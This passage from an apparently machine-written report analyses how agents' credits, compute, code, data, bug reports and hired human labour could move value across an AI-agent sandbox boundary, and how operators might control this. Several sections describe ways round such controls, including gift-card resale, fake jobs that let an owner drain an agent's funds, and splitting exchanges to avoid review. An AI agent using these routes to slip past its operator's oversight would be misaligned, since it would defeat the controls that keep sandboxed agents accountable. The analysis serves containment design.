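The calculation assumes that the models spent the full amount every time, which makes the return look too low. It also leaves out the cost of finding clients, who are unlikely to accept five failures for every success, which makes the return look too high. Even the worst result in the table is about ten times the return from mining cryptocurrency, which recovered around 2% of the value of the compute.

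Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in such tests are well-defined and fairly self-contained, whereas real clients change their minds and leave things out.

Past prices for these jobs may not last, because they date from when people did the work. If thousands of agents compete for $50 bug fixes, the price will fall towards the cost of inference plus the client's cost of checking.

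That checking can be expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human graders with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. Even if the judge accepted every good project, a client who relied on it would have found 65% of the accepted work from GPT-5.5 unusable, and 56% of the work from Opus 4.8. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape.

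Human graders were more reliable. In the original test, three people judged each project and agreed 94.4% of the time. But if an expert charges $50 for the hour it takes to check a $200 project, the check costs a quarter of the project's price. Cheap tests therefore give code an advantage over most other work that agents could sell.

### Bug bounties

Some companies pay for knowledge about code through bug bounty programmes, which reward the first person to report a security flaw privately so that the company can fix it before anyone exploits it. Apple's top award has been $2 million since late 2025, though most awards are far smaller. A flaw found by an agent inside a sandbox could therefore already have a buyer and a published dollar price.

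A report of a flaw is easy to copy, but the full award goes to the first person who submits it. The report becomes worthless to everyone else once the company learns of the flaw, so copies don't gradually lower its price as copies of a program do.

If there is a 2% chance each day that somebody else will report the same flaw, a ten-day review at the boundary reduces the expected award by 18%. At 5% a day, the reduction is 40%. An operator would do better to send reports straight to the affected company, which also limits how many people and agents know about the flaw.

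Arrow's problem remains, since the reporter has to reveal the flaw before the company decides whether to pay. Reporters rely on the company's reputation, because a company known for cheating them would soon receive fewer reports.

The company has to check the reports it receives. An AI agent can take only seconds to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist, while an engineer may need hours to disprove it. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. If other programmes also stopped paying, honest agents would lose this outside price too.

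### Ranges for k

The estimates below are original to this report and cover exports. They assume a ten-day review and fees of 5% to 10%, or 5% for bounties. For data, they allow 10% to 40% for errors and misdescription, plus a loss of 0.1% to 2% of value a day. For tested code, they allow 5% to 30% for hidden defects, plus a loss of 0.1% of value a day.

| What leaves the sandbox | k | Trait that limits it most |
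|---|---|---|
| Dataset that the seller owns | 0.44 to 0.85 | Verifiability |
| Live data feed that loses half its value in a day | close to 0 | Storability |
| Dataset under a licence that forbids resale | 0 | Convertibility |
| Code with good tests that the buyer can run | 0.6 to 0.9 | Verifiability |
| Freelance work that only an AI judge has checked | 0.3 to 0.4 | Verifiability |
| Valid report of a security flaw | 0.57 to 0.78 | Storability |

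Each k for a dataset or program is for the first copy, at its price before anyone else starts selling it. If buyers can resell copies, tested code with a k of 0.9 can bring in almost nothing by the thousandth sale.

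## Claims on human work and other real-world services

An agent that earns money by selling code or data can spend it outside the sandbox by hiring people. Language models can't collect a parcel or check whether a shop is open, so an agent that needs such a task done has to pay somebody to do it. Tomašev and colleagues' "real-world action budget" would cover purchases like these.

### Hiring a person on RentAHuman

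RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026. Agents connect through its API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside services. The steps below come from the developer instructions in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* and the company's own summary in RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*:

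1. The agent registers with a name and an email address and gets an API key. No person has to approve the account.
2. It posts a task, called a bounty, with a price and the number of people it needs. One example offers $35 to collect a package from a post office.
3. People apply, and the agent accepts one or more of them. It can also search the profiles and make an offer to a particular person.
4. The hirer pays into escrow, which holds the money until the work is finished.
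5. The worker does the job and sends the proof that the task asked for, such as a photograph.
6. The hirer approves the proof and releases the money.

For ordinary accounts, step 4 produces a link to a card payment page run by Stripe, so the agent may still need a person to pay. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* lists the stablecoin USDC as a second way to fund the escrow, which could let an agent pay from its own wallet.

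Workers on RentAHuman first received stablecoins, as The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported at launch. When WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried the site that month, a crypto wallet was the only payout method that worked, according to ITC.ua's *Журналіст два дні працював на ШІ з платформи RentAHuman*. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* later described withdrawals through Stripe and an 18% fee on top of the worker's pay. A client therefore spends $118 on $100 of work, so k is about 0.85 if nothing goes wrong. A similar Russian service listed on Glama, a directory of tools for agents, adds 20% and pays in the stablecoin USDT.

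A hirer who is unhappy with the work can open a dispute, which freezes the escrow until RentAHuman's administrators decide. If the hirer of a named worker does nothing, the money goes to the worker automatically. In the instructions' example, this happens two days after the deadline.

According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for the agent's actions and for paying the people the agent hires. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that the law hasn't settled whether the worker's contract is with the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform. The agent has no legal identity, so an unpaid worker can't sue it. If the agent registered with only an email address, the worker may also struggle to find out who owns it.

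### Profiles, listings and paid jobs

RentAHuman's profile count shows how many people want work, not how many have earned anything. Soon after the launch, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* pointed out that the site showed over 160,000 workers but only 81 agents posting jobs.

Two independent studies counted the listings. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every bounty visible on 20 February. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected the bounties that searches returned on 31 May.

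| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| February | Registered workers, according to the site | 539,000 |
| 20 February | Visible bounties | 303 |
| 20 February | Bounties marked as completed | 37 |
| 20 February | Completed bounties that show at least one hired worker | 2 |
| 31 May | Listings, all but one from RentAHuman | 981 |
| 31 May | Listings already cancelled | 531 |
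| Early December | Profiles, according to the site | over 787,000 |

The 303 bounties offered 12,049 places at a median of $25 each. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures for how many of those places had been filled. One passage implies 295, or 2.4%, while a table gives 0.8%. Payment data was unavailable to both studies, so the number of paid jobs is unknown.

Some jobs did take place. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Rogers, however, applied for jobs for two days and earned nothing. He asked for $20 an hour and then $5, but no agent contacted him.

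It is also unclear how many of the employers are agents. After excluding advertisements and other listings that weren't tasks, YeckehZaare counted 779, of which 676 were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as an agent or bot. Liteplo likewise told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most listings. But the labels are unreliable. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 bounties had arrived through the API or MCP, and all 99 were labelled "human". People can use those channels too, so the true share of agents could be higher or lower than a third.

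The company claims in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* that it reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, so this figure doesn't show how much workers earned. Competitors appear to be much smaller, since YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages in May and none on GoHireHumans.

### Proof that somebody did the work

Agents can't visit a site to inspect the work, so they depend on the evidence that workers send. YeckehZaare had two people read every listing and a third settle their disagreements.

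| What the listing required | Share of the 779 tasks |
|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photograph | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |
| Receipt or other financial proof | 10.3% |

A photograph of a shopfront may be a year old or AI-generated. Location data helps only if the worker can't change it. Mehta and Deshkumar saw an account named "Claude" ask for photographs with GPS tags and other metadata intact, but people can edit metadata and fake a phone's location.

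Another seven bounties asked workers to phone a public library and send the answers to an automated system, which apparently accepted them without human review. A worker could have invented the answers. An agent could check them by paying two strangers to make the same call and comparing their answers, though this doubles the cost and fails if the two collude.

Checking a sample of jobs is cheaper than checking them all, but it deters little if a cheat can lose only the fee. Suppose a $25 job takes $20 worth of effort, so an honest worker gains $5, and faking the proof costs nothing. If a second person checks a share p of jobs and always catches a fake, a cheat expects 25(1 − p) dollars, so honesty pays better only when p is above 80%. If the worker also stands to lose a $100 deposit, that threshold falls to 16%. The risk of losing a valuable reputation could deter cheating in the same way.

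Stricter proof can also require workers to reveal their identity or location, and some may want more money for doing so. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that marketplaces need to authenticate evidence without invasive surveillance.

Clients can cheat too. Either Mehta or Deshkumar followed an Instagram page, as a bounty requested, and sent a screenshot with the application. The client neither accepted the application nor paid. A dispute procedure that works by freezing escrow doesn't help a worker who was never hired.

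Fake jobs that suit both sides are the harder problem for a sandbox operator. An agent's owner could register as a worker, have the agent hire them for $1,000, and submit any photograph as proof of the work. The agent would approve it, and nobody would open a dispute. With an 18% fee added, the agent would spend $1,180 and the owner would keep $1,000, or about 85%. Letting an agent hire people therefore also lets its owner withdraw the agent's money at a charge of about 15%.

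### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an experiment of the same name in which the company recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget and had AI agents trade real goods on their behalf. Its model Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then advertised, haggled and agreed deals on Slack without human help. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports 186 deals from more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal.

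Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace at once, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Claude Opus 4.5 powered every agent in two of them, and the other two also used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants exchanged goods in only one version, and they didn't know which until the end. The goods included a snowboard, a folding bicycle and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

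At the end, the employees received their budgets as gift cards, adjusted for what their agents had bought and sold. Someone whose agent sold $50 of goods and bought $20 would have received a $130 card. The trades therefore changed how much the employees could spend in shops, even though the agents never handled money.

Project Deal shows that agents can arrange small real-world trades, but it is a weak test of whether strangers would honour them. The participants worked for the same company, so they could easily complain to a colleague who handed over a broken bicycle. They also traded only with one another, so outside buyers could not close any price gaps.

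### Gift cards, vouchers and bookings

The trades in Project Deal included dog-sitting time. Like a GPU hour, an hour of dog-sitting can't be stored, but a promise of one can keep its value for months. A voucher for a haircut or a prepaid cleaning visit can also keep its value until it expires or the business closes. US law generally requires the money on a shop's gift card to stay valid for at least five years.

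Claims differ more in whether the holder can sell them. Anyone with a gift card's code can usually spend the balance, but a promise from a particular dog-sitter may be worthless to a stranger unless the sitter agrees to work for them. RentAHuman has a tool for canceling a bounty but none for selling a booking to another agent, so k for reselling a booking is zero.

Gift cards have a resale market, so their discounts can serve as a rough proxy for k. The economist Jennifer Pate Offenberg reported in 2007 that cards resold on eBay went for about 15% below face value on average, which gives a k of about 0.85 before selling fees. A dealer would pay the holder less, since it needs to profit on the resale. The range assumed here for popular cards is 0.7 to 0.9, which allows for differences between shops and ways of selling.

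A ten-day wait at the sandbox boundary barely reduces a card's value. Fraud is a bigger problem, because a seller who has kept a copy of the code can spend the balance before the buyer does. Checking the balance at the time of purchase doesn't stop the seller from spending it afterward. A marketplace can reduce this risk by delaying the seller's payment until the buyer has used the card.

Reselling gift cards at these discounts could let holders get around an operator's ban on cashing out. Suppose the operator refuses to exchange credits for dollars but sells $100 gift cards for 1,000 credits each. A holder can resell the card for about $85, so a credit is worth at least 8.5 cents to anyone who can buy and resell the cards. The frequent-flyer miles the ECB describes had a similar gap between what members could officially cash out and what they could obtain.

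The proxy best suits standard claims on large companies. A $100 supermarket card buys $100 of groceries whoever holds it. A prepaid visit from a national cleaning firm is somewhat riskier, because the quality varies and the firm may not serve the buyer's town. A promise of work from one person is riskier still, since that person may fall ill, move away or do the job badly, so 0.85 is more likely to be an upper limit than a typical value for such claims. The eBay figure is nearly two decades old, and agents that compare thousands of offers might find buyers at smaller discounts.

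### What agents must pay, and when wages would rise

People will work for an agent only if it pays at least as well as their alternatives, so outside wages set the minimum an agent must pay. Suppose a courier can earn $20 an hour elsewhere, and an agent offers an errand that takes an hour plus 20 minutes of unpaid travel. The courier needs $26.67 to match the other work. If one client in ten fails to pay, that rises to $29.63, and RentAHuman's fee brings the agent's bill to about $35.

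If the operator exchanges credits at 10 to the dollar, a $35 courier errand costs about 350 credits. A slump inside the sandbox doesn't make couriers cheaper, because they can still work for other people. An agent that resells errands can't charge much more than 350 credits, because its customers could hire a courier themselves. The outside wage therefore sets both a floor and a ceiling on the price of new work, but a voucher that can't be transferred out of the sandbox can still fall below that floor.

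If the operator doesn't exchange credits, the agent has to find a courier who will accept them, perhaps to spend on cheap software or a gift card.

The link also runs the other way, because agents that hire enough people will push up pay. In an invented city, 2,000 couriers each work 10 hours a week at $20 an hour, for a total of 20,000 hours. Assume that 1% higher pay attracts 2% more hours from couriers and leads existing customers to buy 1% fewer. To raise pay by 1%, agents would then have to buy 3% of the original hours:

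0.03 × 20,000 = 600 hours a week, or about $12,000 before platform fees.

On the same assumptions, raising pay by 10% would take around 6,000 hours of work a week and cost about $132,000 a week at the new wage. RentAHuman's early volume was far below either level. Even if all 295 places that may have been filled by 20 February had been one-hour errands in this one city, they would have come to about 150 hours a week and raised pay by about a quarter of one percent.

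Specialists' pay could move much sooner. If a town's three locksmiths together offer 90 hours a week, 3% of the market is less than three hours. Pay for ordinary errands could also jump for an evening if hundreds of agents needed couriers at once, because new workers take time to sign up.

Online tasks draw on a wider labour market. Of the bounties that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, 91.7% allowed remote work. Agents can hire for those jobs wherever pay is lowest, so the floor may be well below the local wage in a rich city, and it takes much more extra demand to raise it. More than a third of the bounties paid less than $10.

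Cheaper inference doesn't make a courier's hour cheaper. If the price of a fixed level of model capability fell 50-fold in a year and wages stayed the same, the $35 spent on an errand would buy 50 times as much model use as before. Agents whose income fell along with the price of inference could afford fewer errands.

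## The assets compared

USDC, the dollar stablecoin, would link sandbox prices to outside prices more closely than any other asset considered here. It costs little to move into or out of the sandbox, loses almost no value during a delay and takes seconds to check. Every other candidate does worse on at least one of these measures or trades in much smaller amounts.

The table collects the estimates from the earlier sections and adds one for bitcoin and ether. Entries marked (m) come from measured data or published terms, sometimes with a little arithmetic. The others are judgements made for this report.

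| Asset | Ways across | Value lost in ten days | Cost of checking | k | Volume that could cross | Limiting trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API credits | In by purchase; out by use or unofficial resale (m) | None before expiry (m) | None from the provider; repeated tests at a reseller | In: 0.95 to 1. Out: 0.05 to 0.3 | Ample in, unknown out | Convertibility |
| DIEM | Both (m) | 0.6% (m) | Seconds | 0.95 to 0.99 | About $20 million of trading a month (m) | None of the three, but trading is thin |
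| GPU reservations, three months or more | Both, where the provider allows resale (m) | 11% of a 90-day booking (m) | A short test once the machine is running | 0.7 to 0.9 | A small part of a very large market | Storability |
| USDC | Both (m) | 0.1% in lost interest | Seconds | 0.98 to 1 | Over $1 billion of trading a day (m) | None of the three, but the issuer can freeze it |
| Bitcoin and ether | Both (m) | None on average, but the price may move 10% either way | Seconds | 0.97 to 1 if the transfer is fast | Large; buying 10,000 bitcoins in a day raised the price 4% (m) | Storability |
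| Datasets the seller owns | Both | 1% to 18% | Can exceed the data's value | 0.44 to 0.85 | Unlimited copies, few known buyers | Verifiability |
| Tested code | Both | 1% | Under a cent for a thousand tests; more for hidden faults | 0.6 to 0.9 | Unlimited copies, at a falling price | Verifiability |
| Gift cards | Both | Almost none | Low, but the seller may still spend the balance | 0.7 to 0.9 | Unknown | Verifiability |
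| One person's promise of work | Bought outside, no resale | Everything, if the date passes | A second visit can double the cost | 0 for resale | At most 295 filled jobs seen on one site in February 2026 (m) | Convertibility |

The k column has no marks because nobody has measured a complete crossing for any of these assets. There is data for some parts of a crossing, such as the 12% fee that AWS charges on a resold reservation.

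*Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (Borri and Shakhnov, 2026) records daily USDC trading of $1.18 billion to $1.91 billion on 14 exchanges in spring 2025. For compute, Baker Botts reports that the CFTC cited academic estimates of $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. Companies arrange most of that in private deals, so only a little of it could change hands at a sandbox boundary.

The 1% loss for code has some support too. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) puts disk storage at $20 per terabyte in 2025 and finds that the hardware cost of a given amount of GPU computing falls by about 30% a year. If a program is worth what it would cost to regenerate, it loses at least 0.1% of its value a day, however cheap it is to keep. The loss would be closer to 1% a day if the price of using a model kept falling 50-fold a year.

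### Inference becomes 40% dearer inside

Suppose a dollar's worth of every asset costs 10 credits inside the sandbox. A shortage then raises the inside price of a dollar's worth of inference to 14 credits. Assume that the prices of GPU hours and new code also rise by 40%, because agents run models on GPUs and use models to write code, and that all other prices stay at 10 credits.

Compute prices have moved much more than this. According to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, renting an H100 cost $8 an hour in early 2024 and less than $2 in late 2025.

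A trader might bring in an asset that now sells for 14 credits and leave with one that still costs 10. The trade makes a profit if the two assets' k values multiply to more than 1/1.4, or about 0.71. In the table, traders who bring an asset in leave with USDC (k = 0.99), and traders who take an asset out first bring in compute (k = 0.95).

| Asset | Direction | What $1 returns | Effect on the outside price |
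|---|---|---|---|
| API credits, used inside | In | $1.32 to $1.39 | None, since the provider sets it |
| GPU hours rented on demand | In | $1.32 to $1.39 | A tiny rise |
| GPU reservations | In | $0.97 to $1.25 | A tiny rise |
| Tested code | In | $0.83 to $1.25 | None, since sellers can make more copies |
| DIEM, if the shortage lasts a month | In | $0.95 to $0.99 | None, since the trade loses money |
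| USDC | Out | $1.30 to $1.33 | None |
| Bitcoin and ether, moved quickly | Out | $1.29 to $1.33 | None |
| Gift cards | Out | $0.93 to $1.20 | Resale discounts may widen |
| Datasets the seller owns | Out | $0.59 to $1.13 | Falls if buyers resell copies |
| One person's promise of work | Neither | Nothing, without resale | None, unless agents hire many more people |

Providers forbid customers to sell API credits, so a trader has to sell a service that uses the model. An agent can also buy inference for its own use by changing sandbox credits into USDC and paying an outside provider. A dollar's worth of inference then costs about 10.6 credits, compared with 14 inside the sandbox. As more agents do this, the premium inside should shrink from 40% to about 6%, at which point buying outside no longer saves credits.

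The shock would barely affect the outside market. If the agents imported 10,000 H100 hours a day at the $2.77 per hour that Al Bayan gives for early October 2026, they would spend $27,700 a day, about 0.002% of even the lower estimate for the whole compute market. The same shock would matter outside if the sandbox used a tenth of the world's compute.

DIEM costs almost as little as USDC to move between the sandbox and the outside economy, but trading it during a one-month shortage would lose money because the buyer pays for years of inference at once. The $30 of credit that a DIEM provides over that month would be worth $42 inside the sandbox. The extra $12 is 0.7% of the token's early-November price of $1,651, which is less than the cost of getting in and out. The shortage would have to last between 12 weeks and nine months for the trade to break even, depending on DIEM's k.

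Agents may also respond by waiting. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) models a shared group of servers where capacity is perishable but some jobs can run at any time before a deadline. In this setup, a buyer whose job can wait until a quiet period never needs to pay more than the quiet-period cost, so waiting flattens prices over the day. Waiting doesn't help if the shortage outlasts the deadlines. The results also suggest that a shortage would spread between AI models that run on the same machines. When demand for the large AI model rose to 1.5 times its usual level at the busiest hour, the spot prices of the small and medium ones each rose by 31%.

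Financial contracts would not protect an agent in this case. *TokenBank* (2026) proposes cash-settled forwards on API prices, which pay the buyer when a published price rises above an agreed one. A shortage confined to the sandbox does not change the published outside price, so the contract pays nothing to an agent whose costs have risen 40%.

### Inference becomes 40% cheaper inside

If the price gap runs the other way and nothing else changes, a dollar's worth of inference, GPU time or code falls to 6 credits. Traders then bring in USDC, sell it for credits and look for something cheap to take out. To profit, they need a k above about 0.61 when they take it out.

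| What leaves the sandbox | What $1 returns |
|---|---|
| API credits, by unofficial resale | $0.08 to $0.50 |
| GPU reservations | $1.16 to $1.49 |
| Tested code | $0.99 to $1.49 |
| DIEM, if the glut lasts a month | $0.95 to $0.99 |
| Freelance work, at the average project price | $1.11 to $1.73 |
| Freelance work, at the median project price | $0.35 to $0.54 |
| Coins mined on GPUs | about $0.03 |

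API credits were the best asset to import during the shortage, but in the current glut they are almost the worst to export. If the operator bans the export of GPU hours, the glut can affect outside markets only through what agents make with the cheap inference. The freelance figures use the rough calculation from the Remote Labor Index and vary widely, so they can't show where the price inside the sandbox would settle.

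Exporting GPU hours from the sandbox would barely lower rents outside it. But even a small sandbox could lower the outside price of a useful program by exporting thousands of copies, although the original shortage would not have noticeably raised that price.

### Does convertibility matter most?

An asset that nobody may transfer, such as API credits under the providers' terms, has a k of zero for sale. This might suggest that convertibility matters most.

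A dataset that its seller owns can cross the boundary in seconds at almost no cost, yet its k may be as low as 0.44. Removing all fees would raise the range of k for such datasets only from 0.44–0.85 to 0.49–0.89. If buyers could check the data perfectly and cheaply, the range would be 0.74–0.94. At the low end, such checks would raise k by 0.30, about six times the 0.05 gained by removing fees.

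Perishability can also reduce k to zero, as when a GPU booking expires during a review. Any of the three traits can do this because k is a product.

Convertibility differs from the other traits mainly because a rule can change it overnight. An operator or issuer can ban transfers by adding a line to its terms, but it can't make a dataset easy to check by doing so. Convertibility is therefore the first trait to consider when deciding whether an asset can link prices inside and outside the sandbox. Among assets that people are allowed to sell, verifiability and storability explain most of the differences.

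### Does the best crossing asset set the exchange rate?

If USDC trades freely inside a sandbox, its price in credits is a reference exchange rate for the dollar. Suppose that price is 10 credits and tested code has a k of 0.8. A dollar's worth of code must cost between 7.9 and 12.6 credits, because outside that range traders would profit by moving code into the sandbox and USDC out, or the reverse. Live data feeds have a k near zero, so their price in credits can be almost anything.

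However, the price of USDC could change from 10 credits, and if it rose to 20, the price range for code would double too. The credit has a fixed value in USDC only if someone with enough reserves promises to exchange the two at a set rate.

In December 2001, Argentina's government restricted the movement of money abroad. *Cross-border trading as a mechanism for implicit capital flight* (Auguste, Dominguez and colleagues, 2006) describes a legal way around the rules. Investors bought shares in Buenos Aires with pesos, converted them into certificates for the same shares that traded in New York, and sold those for dollars. The peso and dollar prices together implied an exchange rate. Just before the official devaluation in January 2002, that rate implied a fall of 40% to 45% in the peso. The shares gave the peso a market exchange rate but did not support its value.

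When several assets can move easily between the sandbox and the outside economy, they should all give about the same exchange rate between the two. *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025) cites research that found much smaller price gaps between markets when traders swapped one cryptocurrency for another than when they used ordinary money. This matches what Makarov and Schoar found for bitcoin and ether.

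The best asset also needs to be able to leave the sandbox in large enough volume. *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (2025) lists withdrawal limits and slow settlement among the reasons that price gaps persist even for coins that are cheap to transfer. If an operator lets only $1,000 of USDC a day out of a sandbox with $1 million of daily trade, the reference rate will mostly reflect how scarce permission to withdraw is.

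### Does blocking one asset weaken the link?

Blocking an asset weakens the link by the difference between its k and that of the next-best route. In the shortage example, compute comes in at a k of 0.95. The table shows how much more compute must cost inside the sandbox than outside before traders can profit from importing it.

| Best way out still open | k | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|
| USDC | 0.99 | 6% |
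| Popular gift cards, at best | 0.90 | 17% |
| Datasets, at best | 0.85 | 24% |
| Poorly tested code | 0.60 | 75% |
| Freelance work that only an AI judge has checked | 0.3 to 0.4 | 163% to 251% |

With a premium of 40%, traders still profit after the operator blocks every cryptocurrency if they can take money out through good gift cards or datasets. Giving a job to the agent's own owner would also work, since it returns about 85% of the money. Traders give up only when no remaining exit has a k above 0.75.

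The European Union's crypto rules led to a partial ban of this kind. USDT, the largest stablecoin, lacked authorisation under them, so several exchanges removed it for European users around the end of March 2025. Borri and Shakhnov compared the four exchanges in their sample that had the largest European audiences with the other ten. USDT trading on the four fell by about 20% relative to the rest, while USDC trading there didn't change significantly. Across all 14 exchanges, USDC's share of trading in the two coins rose only from 17.70% to 18.24%.

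Trade in USDT grew on the other exchanges, which suggests that some trading moved there and that few traders changed coins. The comparison covers only 30 days and four affected exchanges, and one of the ten others, Binance, had also removed USDT for Europeans. Still, the comparison gives an operator reason to expect that a ban at one gateway will mostly send trade to another open gateway.

Getting round the controls in Argentina was cheap. Using the most heavily traded share, Auguste and colleagues estimated that investors paid an average premium of 3% to do so, and just under 6% before the devaluation. They argue that the price gap reflects both the control itself and the cost of the remaining ways round it. Some discounts in Argentina and Venezuela peaked at more than 50%, but these also included the value of turning local money into dollars.

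Blocking should work better when it covers many assets and lasts. Klein (2012), in *Capital Controls*, calls broad, long-standing restrictions "walls" and narrow, temporary ones "gates". He expects walls to be harder to evade because people have fewer alternatives and the government has already paid for surveillance and enforcement. But in data on 44 countries from 1995 to 2010, he found little evidence that either kind affected financial growth or exchange rates once he accounted for national income. Brief price gaps don't show up in his annual figures, so they are only a loose guide to a digital boundary.

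People can also get around a ban by replacing the account instead of the asset. Anthropic added phone checks, card checks and, in April 2026, live selfies for some users. Qian describes suppliers who try to pass these checks with rented phone numbers, faked identity documents or real people recruited in poorer countries. A reseller can replace a banned account within hours.

Conversion by use is harder to block because it relies on ordinary work. Agents that can't export programs may still be able to sell advice. Traders have a substitute unless the operator controls every output or a delay makes the remaining outputs worthless. Either condition would also stop much of the honest work that people want from a sandbox.

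### Rules that change the traits

If balances are non-transferable, holders can use them but not resell them. Honest customers with spare credit then can't sell it to others who run short. OpenAI's gift scheme for ChatGPT is a compromise, because it covers new purchases but not existing balances. The company receives full payment for each gift, but the scheme doesn't help customers who already have too much credit.

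Expiry dates discourage hoarding, but they don't affect a trader who moves credits between the two economies within minutes if the credits last a year. They mainly hurt careful or occasional users. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) notes three drawbacks of artificial currencies with a fixed budget for a fixed period. Somebody has to issue new money regularly, a participant who overspends early can't recover, and the best strategy depends on how much time is left. Agents might overspend on low-value tasks just before the deadline. Staggering the expiry dates would at least keep them from all rushing for the same servers at once.

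Credits can also be restricted to one purpose, as OpenAI does by limiting a credit to the service for which it was issued. In a sandbox, this could stop the two-asset trade partway. A trader who sells compute for credits that buy only compute can't use them to buy USDC or a dataset. With only one asset to trade, the trader always loses money on the round trip. This looks like the most precise of the four rules, since it stops the trade without delaying anyone who uses the credits as intended.

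The drawback is that a user who has surplus compute credits and suddenly needs data has to ask the operator for an exchange. Agents might also swap one kind of credit for another among themselves, which would recreate the general currency, so the rule works only with a ban on transfers.

Requiring human approval delays exchanges and lets a reviewer refuse them. The delay hurts honest sellers of perishable goods most and barely affects holders of USDC, so approval works for USDC exchanges only if the reviewer rejects suspicious ones.

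Reviews are also proportionally more expensive for small users. If each review takes $20 of staff time, that is 20% of a $100 exchange but 0.2% of a $10,000 one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval for higher bids, and an operator could do the same for larger exchanges. The threshold would have to apply to an account's total over a period, or an agent could avoid review by splitting $10,000 into a hundred $100 exchanges.

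### A sandbox with few crossings

All these barriers could make the sandbox pointless. Agents that trade only with one another, and whose work never reaches anyone outside, produce nothing that people can use. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues reject sealing the sandbox completely.

A sandbox can be useful without a currency that people can cash out. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) designs a market in which participants trade air traffic slots for artificial credits instead of real money. The credits have value because they can buy better slots later. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), users bid tokens for a shared resource, and the system redistributes what the winners pay. The average balance stays constant, and users who give way can bid more later.

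A currency may be useful even if nobody can save it. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) gives each buyer a budget of credits to divide among several items. If buyers place a total of 100 credits on an item, a buyer who placed 30 of them has a 30% chance of winning it. Buyers can't exchange, transfer or keep credits, yet the design has a mathematical guarantee on consumer surplus, the benefit buyers receive beyond what they pay.

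These systems produce value outside themselves even though their currency stays inside. For example, a flight that gets a better slot arrives earlier. An agent sandbox could likewise use closed credits to decide which tasks get scarce compute, then send the finished work to users after a review.

Closed credits can also be fairer. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency, so that their assistants have equal bargaining power over shared resources. If users could buy more credits with USDC, the richest could outbid everyone else.

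An operator who wanted few transfers across the sandbox boundary could let in a fixed amount of compute each day, keep credits non-transferable outside the sandbox, and approve each release of finished work. Reviewers would have to inspect the contents of that work, because one approved file can contain a dataset worth more than a month of compute. The operator would also have to decide when to let in more compute, since traders could no longer relieve a shortage. If the daily amount stayed fixed, the 40% premium on inference could last until demand fell.
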